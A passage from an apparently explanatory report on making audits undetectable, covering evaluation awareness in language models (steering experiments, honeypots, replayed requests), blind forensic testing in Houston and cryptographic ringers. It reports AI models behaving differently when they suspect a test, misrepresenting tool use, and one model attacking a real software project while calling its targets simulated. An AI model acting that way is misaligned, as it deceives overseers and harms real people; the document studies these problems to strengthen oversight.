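| | More awareness | 44.7% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
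| | Less awareness | 0.9% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| | More awareness | 27.9% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

The column on suspicion comes from the original requests, not from the tool tasks, so it shows only how strongly each edit worked.

The Qwen3 result is the worrying one for an auditor. The unedited model carried out a fifth of the harmful tasks with real names, and more than twice as many when the edit suppressed its suspicion. If the edited model behaves as Qwen3 does in ordinary use, an audit would report less than half the true rate. QwQ and Distill-Qwen, by contrast, misbehaved more when the edit strengthened their suspicion, so an audit they recognized would make them look worse than they are.

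Some of these changes could be due to chance. If we treat the groups as independent, with about 150 tasks in each, the drop from 36.2% to 28.8% in QwQ is about 1.4 standard errors. The rise from 20.1% to 41.8% in Qwen3 is more than four standard errors.

The unedited models also carried out between 1.7 and 1.9 times as many tasks with fictitious names as with real ones. Abdelnabi and Salem argue that a model should treat both versions alike. One could reply that forging a transcript from a university that does not exist does little harm, so a model that treats the two differently is not inconsistent. Either way, a honeypot with a made-up name does not measure how a model behaves toward real institutions.

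When the models only had to write text, on the original requests and on HarmBench, the edits did not significantly change how often the second language model judged the task done. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that this judge may have missed partial refusals in long answers. The models may also have been less sensitive to testing when they were only writing. Until someone repeats the experiment with a better measure of refusal, the effect has been shown only for tasks with tools.

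The experiment also shows that a comparison without intervention can mislead. Strengthening the suspicion made QwQ carry out more harmful tasks. But among the original responses, QwQ had carried out 16.4% of the tasks when the passage contained suspicion and 38.8% when it did not, which could suggest that suspicion makes the model behave better. The two comparisons used different tasks, but Abdelnabi and Salem believe the pattern in the original responses arose because less harmful requests aroused less suspicion.

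### Why the effect can go either way

Suspecting a test can make a model either more or less likely to comply with a harmful request. If the model suspects a test of its safety, it has a reason to refuse. If it suspects a test of its skill, it has a reason to show that it can do the job, and if it takes the whole scenario for fiction, it may see no harm in complying. Abdelnabi and Salem labeled this last kind of reasoning separately, as "scenario recognition", but it often occurred in the same sentence as suspicion of a test, and their edits changed both. Strengthening suspicion in QwQ raised scenario recognition from 32.0% to 71.2%. The model may therefore have done more harm because it took the victims to be imaginary, rather than because it was trying to pass a test of skill.

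*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates suspicion of a capability test from suspicion of a safety test, and reports that the first predicts compliance. Its rules for sorting the model's reasoning can be reused. A remark that the task "feels like it could be a test of some kind" counts as neither, because it does not identify what the test is for. If the model wonders whether it can produce the requested information, that counts as suspicion of a capability test. Thinking about ethics or the law does not count as suspicion of a safety test unless the model thinks the user is testing its safety. Without this last rule, every careful refusal would count as recognition, and recognition would seem to cause refusals.

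Here too, a model's description of the task may predict its behavior without causing it. A model already inclined to comply might describe the task as a test of its skill before complying. But the distinction explains how the same audit can overstate misconduct in one model and understate it in another. A supervisor who records only whether the model mentioned a test will average the two effects and may find no effect.

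### Whether steering shows what it seems to

The most obvious objection to steering is that it may damage the model in general. Altering 800 rows of weights might undo the model's training to refuse, which would change its behavior for reasons unrelated to tests. The counting method makes this worse, because a confused model would count as more harmful if it filled in every form it saw and as safer if it garbled the form.

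The results for QwQ and Distill-Qwen partly answer the objection that the edits cause general damage. Both models behaved worse after an edit in one direction and, if anything, better after an edit in the other, whereas general damage should shift behavior the same way both times. The objection applies much more to Qwen3, which carried out more harmful tasks after both edits. Edits away from awareness could also be up to five times as strong as edits toward it (α as low as −0.35, compared with at most 0.07), and Qwen3's large change came from an edit away from awareness.

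The probe may also have learned more than suspicion. Many of the suspicious passages went on to discuss guidelines and refusal, as in "the user might be testing my compliance, so I should stay firm", while the contrasting passages were mostly about getting the task done. Suppressing the direction that separates the two sets could therefore suppress caution along with suspicion. In one of Abdelnabi and Salem's examples, the edited model no longer mentioned tests but still refused, so the edit does not always remove caution. In another, the edited model went ahead with a task it had refused before the edit.

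A supervisor can test for damage by making edits of the same size in random directions. If these raise misconduct as much as the real edit does, suspicion is not the cause. Abdelnabi and Salem's main experiments do not include this comparison. It also helps to check that the edited model still agrees to do harmless tasks and still solves ordinary problems correctly. Increasing α in small steps is useful too, because an effect that grows steadily with α is more convincing than one that appears only when the edit is strong enough to disrupt the model's behavior in general.

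To test steering, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (notes in program code about the kind of data a variable holds) when it classified a task as a test, but not when it classified the task as real use. They also trained it to treat a certain cue as a sure sign of a test. Adding a steering vector made the model write code as if it were in use, even when the cue was present. They had derived the vector from the original model, before it learned the habit, as a supervisor would have to do with an unknown reaction. However, type hints are harmless, and a habit that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to switch off than one that a model picked up by itself.

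Another objection is that the suspicion a model voices may not drive its actions. The model might decide first and mention the test afterwards, or it might react to a cue without writing anything about it. Abdelnabi and Salem's figures suggest that most of QwQ's response to fictitious names did not depend on voicing suspicion. With suspicion almost gone from its reasoning, QwQ still carried out 53.0% of the tasks with fictitious names and 28.8% of those with real ones. That 24-point gap is nearly three quarters of the original 34-point gap.

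The Qwen3 results support the same conclusion. Without steering, the model voiced suspicion in 22.9% of the original requests, but steering it to suppress suspicion raised harmful conduct on the tool tasks with fictitious names by 30.5 percentage points. If the rate of suspicion was similar on those tasks, turning every suspicious refusal into compliance would not explain the whole rise. Either Qwen3 was reacting to tests without mentioning them, which would mean that counting remarks understates the problem, or steering also removed some of its caution, which would mean that steering overstates it.

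### Evidence from the developers

The best evidence that voiced suspicion does matter comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested, and their experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. They therefore could not rule out that recognizing the tests caused part of the improvement.

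This is a new form of the problem in the CDC program. A supervisor might train a model and then find thirty times fewer violations in testing. If the training also made the model quicker to suspect a test, its conduct toward customers may have improved less than the test results indicate. To separate the two effects, the supervisor can compare the trained model with the earlier version on tasks where neither shows any suspicion, though either may still have suspicions it doesn't voice.

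Anthropic tried steering on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported the results in its 2025 system card. Suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made some kinds of misbehavior more frequent. A developer can run this experiment on its newest model before release, but an outside auditor usually cannot.

These results come from models that their developers have since replaced, and the size of the effect does not carry over to newer ones. Even among Abdelnabi and Salem's three models, which all belong to or derive from the same Qwen family and have the same number of parameters, the same kind of edit doubled harmful conduct in one and reduced it in another.

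Recognition can also spoil a test of ability. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a model had recognized BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, and that this had compromised its answers.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Whether an experiment can find an effect depends mostly on how common the misconduct is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as Qwen3's, from 20% to 42%, a supervisor needs about 70 runs in each condition. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, also a doubling, takes about 1,140 runs in each condition. It is therefore hardest to rule out an effect in models that rarely misbehave. If a supervisor runs 100 tasks with suspicion suppressed and sees no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

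The runs should also cover many different tasks, because a thousand repetitions of one honeypot show precisely how the model treats that honeypot but not how it treats others. As in the blood lead study, a small average effect may consist of a large effect in a few places. The supervisor should therefore compare the two conditions task by task and look closely at the tasks where they differ most.

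## Building checks that look like real work

If a supervisor finds that participants can pick out the checks, the supervisor has to build better ones. The most reliable way is to start from a real task and change as little as possible, because real tasks have the ordinary wording, clutter and difficulty that invented ones tend to lack.

### From a real task to a check

Suppose the photograph company needs 50 new checks. It begins by drawing photographs at random from those now waiting for labels. The usual mistake is to draw from whatever is easy to reach, such as last year's files or a single city. The company can detect this by comparing the sources and dates of the checks with those of current work.

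The company next needs answers it can trust, which real tasks rarely come with. Two staff members can label each photograph independently, and a third can settle disagreements. Some photographs will remain unsettled, such as one in which a dark shape at the roadside could be a person or a post. If the company draws 400 photographs, a fifth of them hard, and staff cannot settle half of the hard ones, only 40 of the remaining 360, or 11%, will be hard. Choosing checks at random from those 360 would raise the loss needed to protect hard photographs from 20g to about 35g. The company can avoid this by choosing 10 hard photographs and 40 easy ones, provided workers cannot tell which hard photographs the staff settled.

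Wrong answers in the company's records also make good workers fail checks. If 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, a worker who makes no mistakes will still fail at least one of 50 checks about 39% of the time. When several good workers agree with each other on a check and disagree with the record, the record may be wrong.

Asking many workers is cheaper than using staff, and software can manage it. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) proposes "adaptive exploration", using the answers so far to decide what to ask next, but tests it only in a simplified model. Any such method makes hard checks much more expensive than easy ones. Suppose workers are right 95% of the time on an easy photograph, and the company keeps asking until one answer leads by two votes. That takes 2.2 votes on average and gives the right answer 99.7% of the time. If workers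 are right only 60% of the time, the same reliability requires a lead of 15 votes, which takes about 75 votes on average. A company with a fixed budget will therefore get easy checks unless it sets money aside for hard ones. If most workers get a photograph wrong, more votes make the wrong answer look more certain.

The company then changes only what it must. A photograph may need only a new file name. If a task contains names, dates or serial numbers, the replacements must agree with each other and with the rest of the task. Mistakes show up as contradictions, such as a new case with an old number. To find subtler traces, the company can make the same kinds of replacement in other real tasks and test whether a recognizer can tell the altered tasks from untouched ones.

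Checks should enter through the same channel as real tasks. To choose a time, the company can pick a recent real task at random and copy its weekday and hour, which gives the checks the same daily and weekly pattern as real work. Checks should also resemble real tasks in what happens afterwards. If customers often send follow-up questions about real tasks but never about checks, workers will learn which tasks were checks and can look for what those had in common.

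Nobody who deals with the worker should know which tasks are checks. A dispatcher who knows may give checks to the best worker or ask for them sooner. The signs of such a leak are a difference in turnaround or assignment between checks and real tasks, or one team that recognizes far more checks than the others.

Before using the checks, the company mixes them with real tasks and tests whether a recognizer can find them. It retires the checks after use because workers remember them and tell each other about them. If the pass rate on old checks climbs from 80% to 95% over six months while the rate on fresh checks stays at 80%, the old answers have probably leaked.

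### The Houston program

Physical evidence is much harder to imitate than a photograph because it comes with packaging, forms and a police file, and an officer can answer questions about it. Houston's toxicology analysts could once read the whole police file, including the offense report, and one call to the officer could have exposed an invented case.

The laboratory therefore put a division of case managers between its analysts and the police. It began setting up the division around September 2015, when it also sent its first four blind samples through toxicology, and had fully staffed it by mid-December. The main purpose was to prevent bias. A fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed, for example, may be more likely to find a match. The division also made blind testing practical. Case managers collect the evidence from the police property room, deliver it to the laboratory's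 sections and deal with most of the officers' questions. A toxicology analyst now receives tubes of blood with a bar-coded number and learns only the type of offense, because cases involving a death need extra tests. DNA analysts still see more, since they may need the full report to decide which part of a shirt to test.

When the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) first announced the program, the director of its quality division conceded that analysts are likely to be more careful when they know they are being tested, even though laboratory policy told them to treat tests as routine. Her division prepares the blind cases. It reserves a real police case number for each one, in sequence with current cases, and submits the request under the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The sample goes to the police property room first, so it has the usual barcodes and custody record when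 a case manager picks it up.

In toxicology, an officer and the person who draws the blood each fill in part of the form, so the quality staff imitate two people's handwriting. Analysts noticed that the writing was more legible than that of many police officers, so the staff switched to their nondominant hands. In another case, a case manager who did not know which samples were blind put several in one rack, where their nearly consecutive case numbers and similar alcohol concentrations made them recognizable. The laboratory now tells case managers which numbers are blind so that each rack contains only one, and it spreads its submissions over more days. Telling case managers keeps the blind samples apart, but it also increases the number of people who could accidentally reveal them. Spreading the submissions widely enough might have made telling them unnecessary.

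*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 of these samples. Eighty-nine contained no alcohol, and the rest had one of five concentrations. Every result was satisfactory, but samples with a nominal concentration of 0.08 grams per 100 milliliters, the legal limit for drivers in Texas, measured 0.075 on average and never more than 0.078. The difference is within the laboratory's measurement uncertainty, and the nominal figures are theoretical, so it doesn't show that the laboratory favors drivers. But a supervisor who recorded only passes and failures would have missed the difference.

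The manager of the firearms section makes the planted samples with an assistant who does no comparisons. They fire borrowed guns, guns from the laboratory's collection and guns that the police were about to destroy, and the manager examines the marks so that the samples vary in difficulty. They often use two guns of the same make and model to make the comparison harder. Bullets fired into a water tank come out cleaner than bullets from a body or a wall, so they have also fired into other materials, including a cow's liver. Houston police scan cartridge cases into a national database before the laboratory sees them, so one without an entry would look suspicious. The manager lets the police scan the planted ones too, but uses guns with no history in the database so that no invented crime gets linked to a real one. Despite these precautions, one analyst recognized a gun from the property room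 because it "smelled familiar".

To create fingerprint checks, five volunteers handle objects such as sunglasses, hats and knives, and the county sheriff's office adds their prints to the regional database under invented names. One staff member recognized a sample as a check and said nobody holds a crowbar like that. No examiner should see the same volunteer's prints twice, so with ten examiners, five volunteers can supply at most 50 samples before the laboratory has to delete their records and recruit new volunteers.

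The laboratory buys prepaid phones for its digital section and has acquaintances call and text them for a while to create a history. It had not found an acceptable way to enter invented DNA profiles in the state and national databases, so its blind samples could not test that step.

Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory had submitted 973 blind cases since 2015 and completed 901 of them by the end of 2018. The other 72 are worth checking because, although they may be a harmless backlog, analysts may have set aside cases they suspected were tests. The overall discovery rate was 5.7% (51 of 901), but it varied between sections. Fingerprint staff recognized only four of 141 samples, and toxicologists recognized fewer than 5% of their first 317. If toxicology stayed below 5% for the rest of 2018, at least 28 of the 51 discoveries came from the 379 samples in the remaining sections, a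 rate of at least 7%.

Analysts seem to have reported only strong suspicions that a case was blind. The director gave $10 gift cards for correct reports and charged a dollar for wrong ones, so an analyst who cared only about the money should have reported any case with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being blind. In about four years the director handed out about a dozen cards (evidently not every discovery earned one) and collected a couple of dollars. Analysts who were right that often must have kept many weaker suspicions to themselves. A supervisor who wants to hear those as well could ask analysts for the percentage chance that each case is blind.

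### Altering finished work

Preparing checks by hand is slow, and software can produce many more. In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues at the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower proposed adding known errors to finished work that is known to be correct. For example, a program might replace the phone number in a verified business listing with another company's. The supervisor knows the right answer because the program added the error. The errors can target the mistakes workers most often miss, and one verified listing can produce many checks.

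An inserted error can itself reveal a check. A randomly chosen phone number may have an area code from the other side of the country, while the errors in real listings tend to be outdated numbers or swapped digits. It is safer to copy errors that customers or reviewers have found in past work, and to test whether a recognizer can tell the inserted errors from genuine ones.

Inserted errors may also be too common. Suppose 5% of real listings contain an error and all 50 checks in a batch of 1,000 do. About 48 of the 950 real listings then contain an error, so a listing with an error has roughly an even chance of being a check. A worker could also pass every check by marking every listing as wrong. If the company alters only 10 of the 50 checks, only 17% of the listings with errors are checks, and a worker who marks every listing as wrong fails the 40 unaltered checks. But a worker who marks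 every listing as correct now fails only 10 of the 1,000 tasks, so L must exceed 100g instead of 20g.

This cue doesn't save a worker any effort, because the worker has to check the phone number to find the error. It is much more dangerous if the participant might misbehave after doing the work. For example, a language model reviewing another model's code could read everything carefully, report the bugs that look planted and withhold the genuine ones. In such an audit, the inserted bugs have to resemble genuine bugs in both type and frequency.

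### Replaying real requests

Developers of language models have millions of real requests to build checks from. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI called this approach "production evaluations" in 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the successor by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers choose a user's message at random, delete everything after it and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about having used a tool. The requests have no stored answers, so the audit depends on the grader's accuracy.

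To check whether the replayed conversations looked like tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify each transcript as a test or real use. It labeled 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests often had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions.

This is the best case for the method because GPT-5.2 wrote both the earlier replies and the new ones. In an audit of an unreleased model, the earlier replies and the new ones come from different models, and Li and colleagues found that replacing the last few messages doesn't remove the original model's influence.

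OpenAI could also test realism without a recognizer, by comparing its forecasts with what happened after release. Among the kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, replaying predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They beat that assumption mainly where rates had changed substantially.

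The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. So an audit built from real requests can still be wrong by a factor of 20 because of how the replies are produced.

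Privacy rules limit which requests the developer can use. The researchers took conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business customers' conversations and requests from other companies' software, and automatically removed identifying information. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. A model that knew this could be certain that any request with an attachment was real, as workers could with the night photographs. A sample can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

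Outside auditors can use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

Replaying is hardest when the model uses tools, because its commands could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw both versions of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated version as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network.

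### Simulating a workplace

Some misbehavior is too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real requests, so supervisors build honeypots. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates this work. One language model, the auditor, simulates the user and the results of every tool the tested model calls, and another model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Donating open source Petri*.

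An auditor model left to improvise tends to create suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added realism filters, including a classifier that flags implausible moves by the auditor. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. This raised the "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate measures how hard it is to tell audit transcripts from real ones. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* tripled the win rate by having the auditor's messages criticized and revised and by running the audit inside a real coding agent's software.

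Kissane and colleagues found that making their audits more realistic did not significantly change how often the models cheated. Recognizing a check may have had little effect on whether the models cheated, or the checks may still have been too easy to recognize for the added realism to matter.

The UK AI Security Institute built a more elaborate simulation on top of Petri, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The team intercepted the messages that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to the company's servers, and copied the assistant's tools and way of working. The tested models then worked as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research.

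To test the simulation separately from its unusual tasks, the researchers took ordinary tasks from their own staff's Claude Code sessions and reran them in the simulated workplace. Models then saw a real session next to a simulated one and had to say which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. If we treat 62% as an AUROC and repeat the earlier calculation, L has to exceed about 44g instead of 20g, a modest increase compared with the 205g required at an AUROC of 0.89.

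The sabotage tasks themselves remained recognizable. Models often pointed out that the situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than ordinary work. Souly and colleagues argue that this would do no harm if such tasks were equally common in real use, because models would be just as suspicious there. A developer whose staff already use models for safety research could come closer to meeting that condition by basing the scenarios on their requests.

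Discarding runs in which the model says it is being tested can hide recognition instead of preventing it. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try again when the model makes such a remark. If a model recognizes 60% of the checks and says so in half of those cases, it will still have recognized the check in 43% of the runs left after the auditor discards those with remarks. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the final attempt, for any attempt and for the average over all attempts. Averaged over all attempts, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage.

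Newer models may recognize a simulation that earlier models took for real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. The researchers left Astra out of some of their other experiments for this reason. A supervisor therefore has to retest the checks with every new model.

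### Tuning checks to one recognizer

If a supervisor keeps revising checks until a recognizer fails, the recognizer may have failed on the final version only by luck. Suppose the company makes 20 versions of its checks, each with a true AUROC of 0.60, and tests each version with 50 checks and 500 real tasks. The lowest of the 20 measured values will be about 0.52 on average, close to the 0.50 expected from chance. Testing the chosen version again on fresh checks and fresh real tasks would give about 0.60 on average.

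Fresh tasks don't help if the recognizer has a blind spot, because the supervisor may have removed only the cues that recognizer uses. Williams and colleagues partly guarded against this by alternately improving their judge and their simulated tools over eight rounds. Their 49.5% still applies only to the kind of judge they had been working against. It is better to keep at least one recognizer, such as a model from another company or a group of experienced workers, out of the revisions. If the AUROC of the recognizer used in the revisions falls from 0.80 to 0.52 while the other's stays at 0.75, most of the cues are still there.

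Win rates may also be misleading. Menon and Aranguri (2026), in *Measuring eval awareness*, found that judge models rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in a pair. Win rates also implied more realism than the same judges' ratings of single transcripts, by 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap for Sonnet is at least as large as the whole 28-point improvement that Kissane and colleagues reported. That improvement may still be real, because the same bias would affect the figures before and after. But a win rate near 50% from a single judge is weak evidence that checks are well hidden.

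### Making real work look more like a test

A supervisor who can't make the checks look real enough can instead make real tasks look more like checks. If 80% of checks and 20% of real tasks look planted, L must exceed 77g. Making 60% of real tasks look planted lowers the threshold to 39g without any change to the checks. Ivanov, who builds tests for language models, calls it "an acceptable byproduct" if models come to suspect tests in real use, because the aim is that they can't tell tests from real use.

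Making real work look like a check is often harmless when people do the work. A laboratory could send some patients' samples in the packaging it uses for proficiency tests, and analysts would take more care with them.

With language models it is riskier, because a model that thinks real people are simulated may see no harm in hurting them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real stranger's software project. It had described the people it was targeting as simulated. This belief may have been more an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in reruns the model often continued the attack even when it said, in answer to a separate question, that a real person would be harmed. Still, a supervisor should hesitate to give models more reasons to think that nothing around them is real.

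A safer approach is to make real and planted tasks look alike without suggesting that either is fictitious. In Houston, a real driver's blood and a planted sample reach the analyst in bar-coded tubes with the same sparse label. A company that runs a language model can likewise pass real and planted requests through the same template, and tell the model that any of its work may affect real people and that someone may review it.

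## Hiding checks with cryptography

However well a check imitates real work, someone may later find a way to recognize it. In some kinds of outsourced computing, the supervisor can prove that participants cannot pick out the checks, or that they could do so only by breaking a trusted form of encryption. These proofs cover a narrow range of work, and a participant who cannot recognize any single check may still learn something useful, such as when it is safe to stop.

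### Ringers and stopping early

Golle and Mironov's ringers are the simplest case. Suppose a supervisor has the digital fingerprint of a lost password. Computing a password's fingerprint is quick, but nobody knows how to work backward, so participants have to try candidates one by one. Each participant gets a million candidates. The supervisor secretly picks 10 of them at random as ringers and mixes their fingerprints with the real one. The participant must report every candidate that produces any of the 11 fingerprints, and the supervisor pays only if the answers include all 10 ringers.

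The participant cannot tell which of the 11 fingerprints is the real one, but it can stop searching once it has found 10 of the passwords, because the missing one is probably the lost password, which most likely lies in another participant's range.

Ten random positions divide the range into 11 gaps of equal average length. The participant skips only the last gap, so it searches 10/11 of the range on average, or 91%. With n ringers, the average is

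n / (n + 1)

Golle and Mironov give a slightly lower figure, 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for 10 ringers. The difference matters only when there are very few ringers. For a single ringer their figure is zero, although the participant has to search half the range on average before finding it. With 10 ringers, if the lost password is in this participant's range, the participant has a one-in-11 chance of stopping before reaching it. Adding ringers raises the average share searched only slowly, and reaching 99% takes 99 of them.

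A better repair hides how many ringers there are to find. The supervisor adds *bogus ringers*, which are fingerprints of passwords outside the participant's range. The list now has 2n ringers, and a random number of them, at least about half, are genuine. Each possible number of genuine ringers is half as likely as the number just below it.

Suppose the participant has searched a share q of the range and found k ringers. Each further ringer was half as likely to exist and has a probability of 1 − q of lying in the unsearched part. By Bayes' rule, the chance that none are left is about

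((1 + q) / 2)^(k+1)

If the participant has searched 90% of the range and found 12 ringers, stopping would save a tenth of the work at a 49% risk of losing all the pay. After 99% of the range, stopping would save 1% of the work at a 6% risk. As long as the pay covers the cost of the work, the participant does better to finish.

Golle and Mironov call the share of the range that such a calculating participant completes the *coverage*. With bogus ringers, they guarantee a coverage of at least

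1 − 1/(n·2^(n+1)) − (4/n)^n

The first deduction, 1/(n·2^(n+1)), covers the case where all 2n ringers are genuine. This happens with probability about 1/2^n, and the participant can then tell that it has found them all and skips about 1/(2n) of the range. The deduction is the product of these two numbers. The other deduction is much larger for short lists. The table compares the guarantee with the average for basic ringers when both lists have the same length.

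| n | Ringers on the list (2n) | Average share searched, all ringers genuine | Guaranteed coverage with bogus ringers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 88.9% | none |
| 6 | 12 | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.2% | 99.98% |

At n = 10, the supervisor computes 20 fingerprints to make the participant compute nearly all of a million.

With *magic ringers*, the supervisor loosens its description of a match so that some candidates match by chance, in addition to the planted ones. The participant has to report all the matches and cannot tell which of them the supervisor already knew. For example, the supervisor might reveal only the first four characters of each fingerprint. If each character can take 16 values, about 15 of the million candidates will match any given ringer by accident. The participant cannot tell from the number of matches when it has found them all, because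 even the supervisor does not know the total. If it stops after 90% of the range, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one of 10 planted ringers. The drawback is that the supervisor has to sort through more than 150 reported matches.

### Work that ringers fit

Ringers suit this search because computing a fingerprint is easy, reversing it is practically impossible, and any password in the range makes a plausible check. Many other computations lack one of these properties. Szajda, Lawson and Owen (2003), in *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, use two searches for the key to an encrypted message to show how small the difference between a suitable and an unsuitable computation can be.

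In one search, the supervisor has the message in both plain and encrypted form and wants the key that turns one into the other. To make a ringer, it encrypts the plain message with a random key and adds the result to the list of targets. In the other search, the supervisor has only the encrypted message, and participants must report any key that decrypts it into readable text. A ringer would have to be a wrong key that also produces readable text. Finding such keys may take more computation than giving every task to two participants.

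Szajda and colleagues extend ringers to optimization problems, such as finding the shortest route through 50 cities. The supervisor needs good routes to plant, but finding them in advance would mean doing much of the work itself. If it plants mediocre routes instead, a participant who finds many shorter ones will recognize the planted routes and can return them while withholding the better ones.

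Their solution is to let the first participants produce the checks. The supervisor gives a small share of the tasks to two participants each, compares their answers, and keeps the best routes as ringers for everyone else. If the first round covers 2% of the tasks, it will almost certainly contain at least 100 of the 10,000 best routes. This uses far less computing than duplicating every task, but it takes at least twice as long because most participants have to wait for the first round to finish. If both participants on an early task collude, they can also get a false result accepted, which the supervisor may discover only when an honest participant contradicts it later.

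The wording of the instructions can still reveal the ringers. Suppose the known good routes are 412, 415 and 420 kilometers long. If the supervisor asks for any route of exactly those lengths, or any shorter than 412, participants can see which lengths it already knows. If it asks for the 10 best routes, a range with many good routes may push the ringers off the list, and the supervisor can't tell whether the participant searched the whole range. Asking for every route shorter than 421 kilometers avoids both problems but may produce a very large number of answers.

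Checks are easier to hide in Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeats a random experiment many times to estimate a probability. A starting number, or seed, determines all the random choices in a run, so two computers with the same seed and program should get the same result. The supervisor can run one seed itself and send it to a participant along with 19 others. The participant has to run all 20 properly because any of them might be the known one. Szajda and colleagues suggest using the same known seed for all participants to save work. But if each participant's other seeds are different, participants can find the check by comparing lists, as workers can with shared gold questions.

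Ringers do not work when each step of a task depends on the one before. Testing whether a very large number is prime, for example, takes a long chain of calculations, with no separate inputs to hide a check among. For such tasks, Szajda and colleagues duplicate only part of the work. Five participants share four tasks, which the supervisor divides into segments, reshuffling the assignments after each one. Two of the five do the same work in every segment, so each participant has a 40% chance of being checked. With 10 segments, someone who cheats in all of them has a 99.4% chance of being caught, but someone who cheats in only one has a 60% chance of escaping detection.

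### Tests inside an encrypted computation

Fully homomorphic encryption can hide checks in almost any computation because it lets a computer work on data it cannot read. The supervisor encrypts an input x and sends it to the participant, who runs an agreed function F on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted result. The supervisor then decrypts this result to get F(x).

*Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) uses fully homomorphic encryption to make a planted check indistinguishable from a real task. The paper starts with a case that needs no encryption, in which the real input x is a random draw from a known distribution. The supervisor draws an input r from the same distribution in advance and computes F(r). When x arrives, the supervisor sends x and r in random order and accepts the answer to x only if the answer to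 r is correct.

To get a false result accepted, the participant must answer r correctly and x incorrectly. Because x and r come from the same distribution and appear in random order, the participant is exactly as likely to answer only r incorrectly as to answer only x incorrectly. These two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so each has probability at most 1/2, however much computing power the participant has.

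Real inputs are rarely random draws, and a participant who knows x can give a wrong answer for x alone. Encryption prevents this. The supervisor uses an encrypted string of zeros as its check and computes the correct response in advance. Later it encrypts x and sends the two ciphertexts in random order. Encryption adds fresh randomness each time, so even two encryptions of the same string look different, and a participant without the key cannot feasibly tell an encryption of zeros from an encryption of x.

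Chung and colleagues prove that cheating still succeeds with probability at most a negligible amount more than 1/2. They imagine replacing the encryption of x with a second encryption of zeros. Both items are then of the same kind, so the earlier argument limits the participant's success to 1/2. If the participant did noticeably better with the encryption of x, one could tell encryptions of x from encryptions of zeros by running the participant and measuring how often it spoils only the item being tested, which would break the encryption.

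This guarantee holds even though the total variation distance is 1, the worst possible value. Each encrypted item decrypts to only one input, so a recognizer with unlimited computing power could work out that input. The supervisor assumes that no participant has that much power.

A one-in-two chance of getting away with it is too high, so the supervisor sends several copies. With c separately encrypted checks and c separately encrypted copies of x, all shuffled, it accepts the result only if every check is right and all the copies of x give the same answer. A cheat has to spoil all c copies of x in the same way without touching a single check. It must therefore guess which c of the 2c items are real, and its chance of doing so is, apart from a negligible amount,

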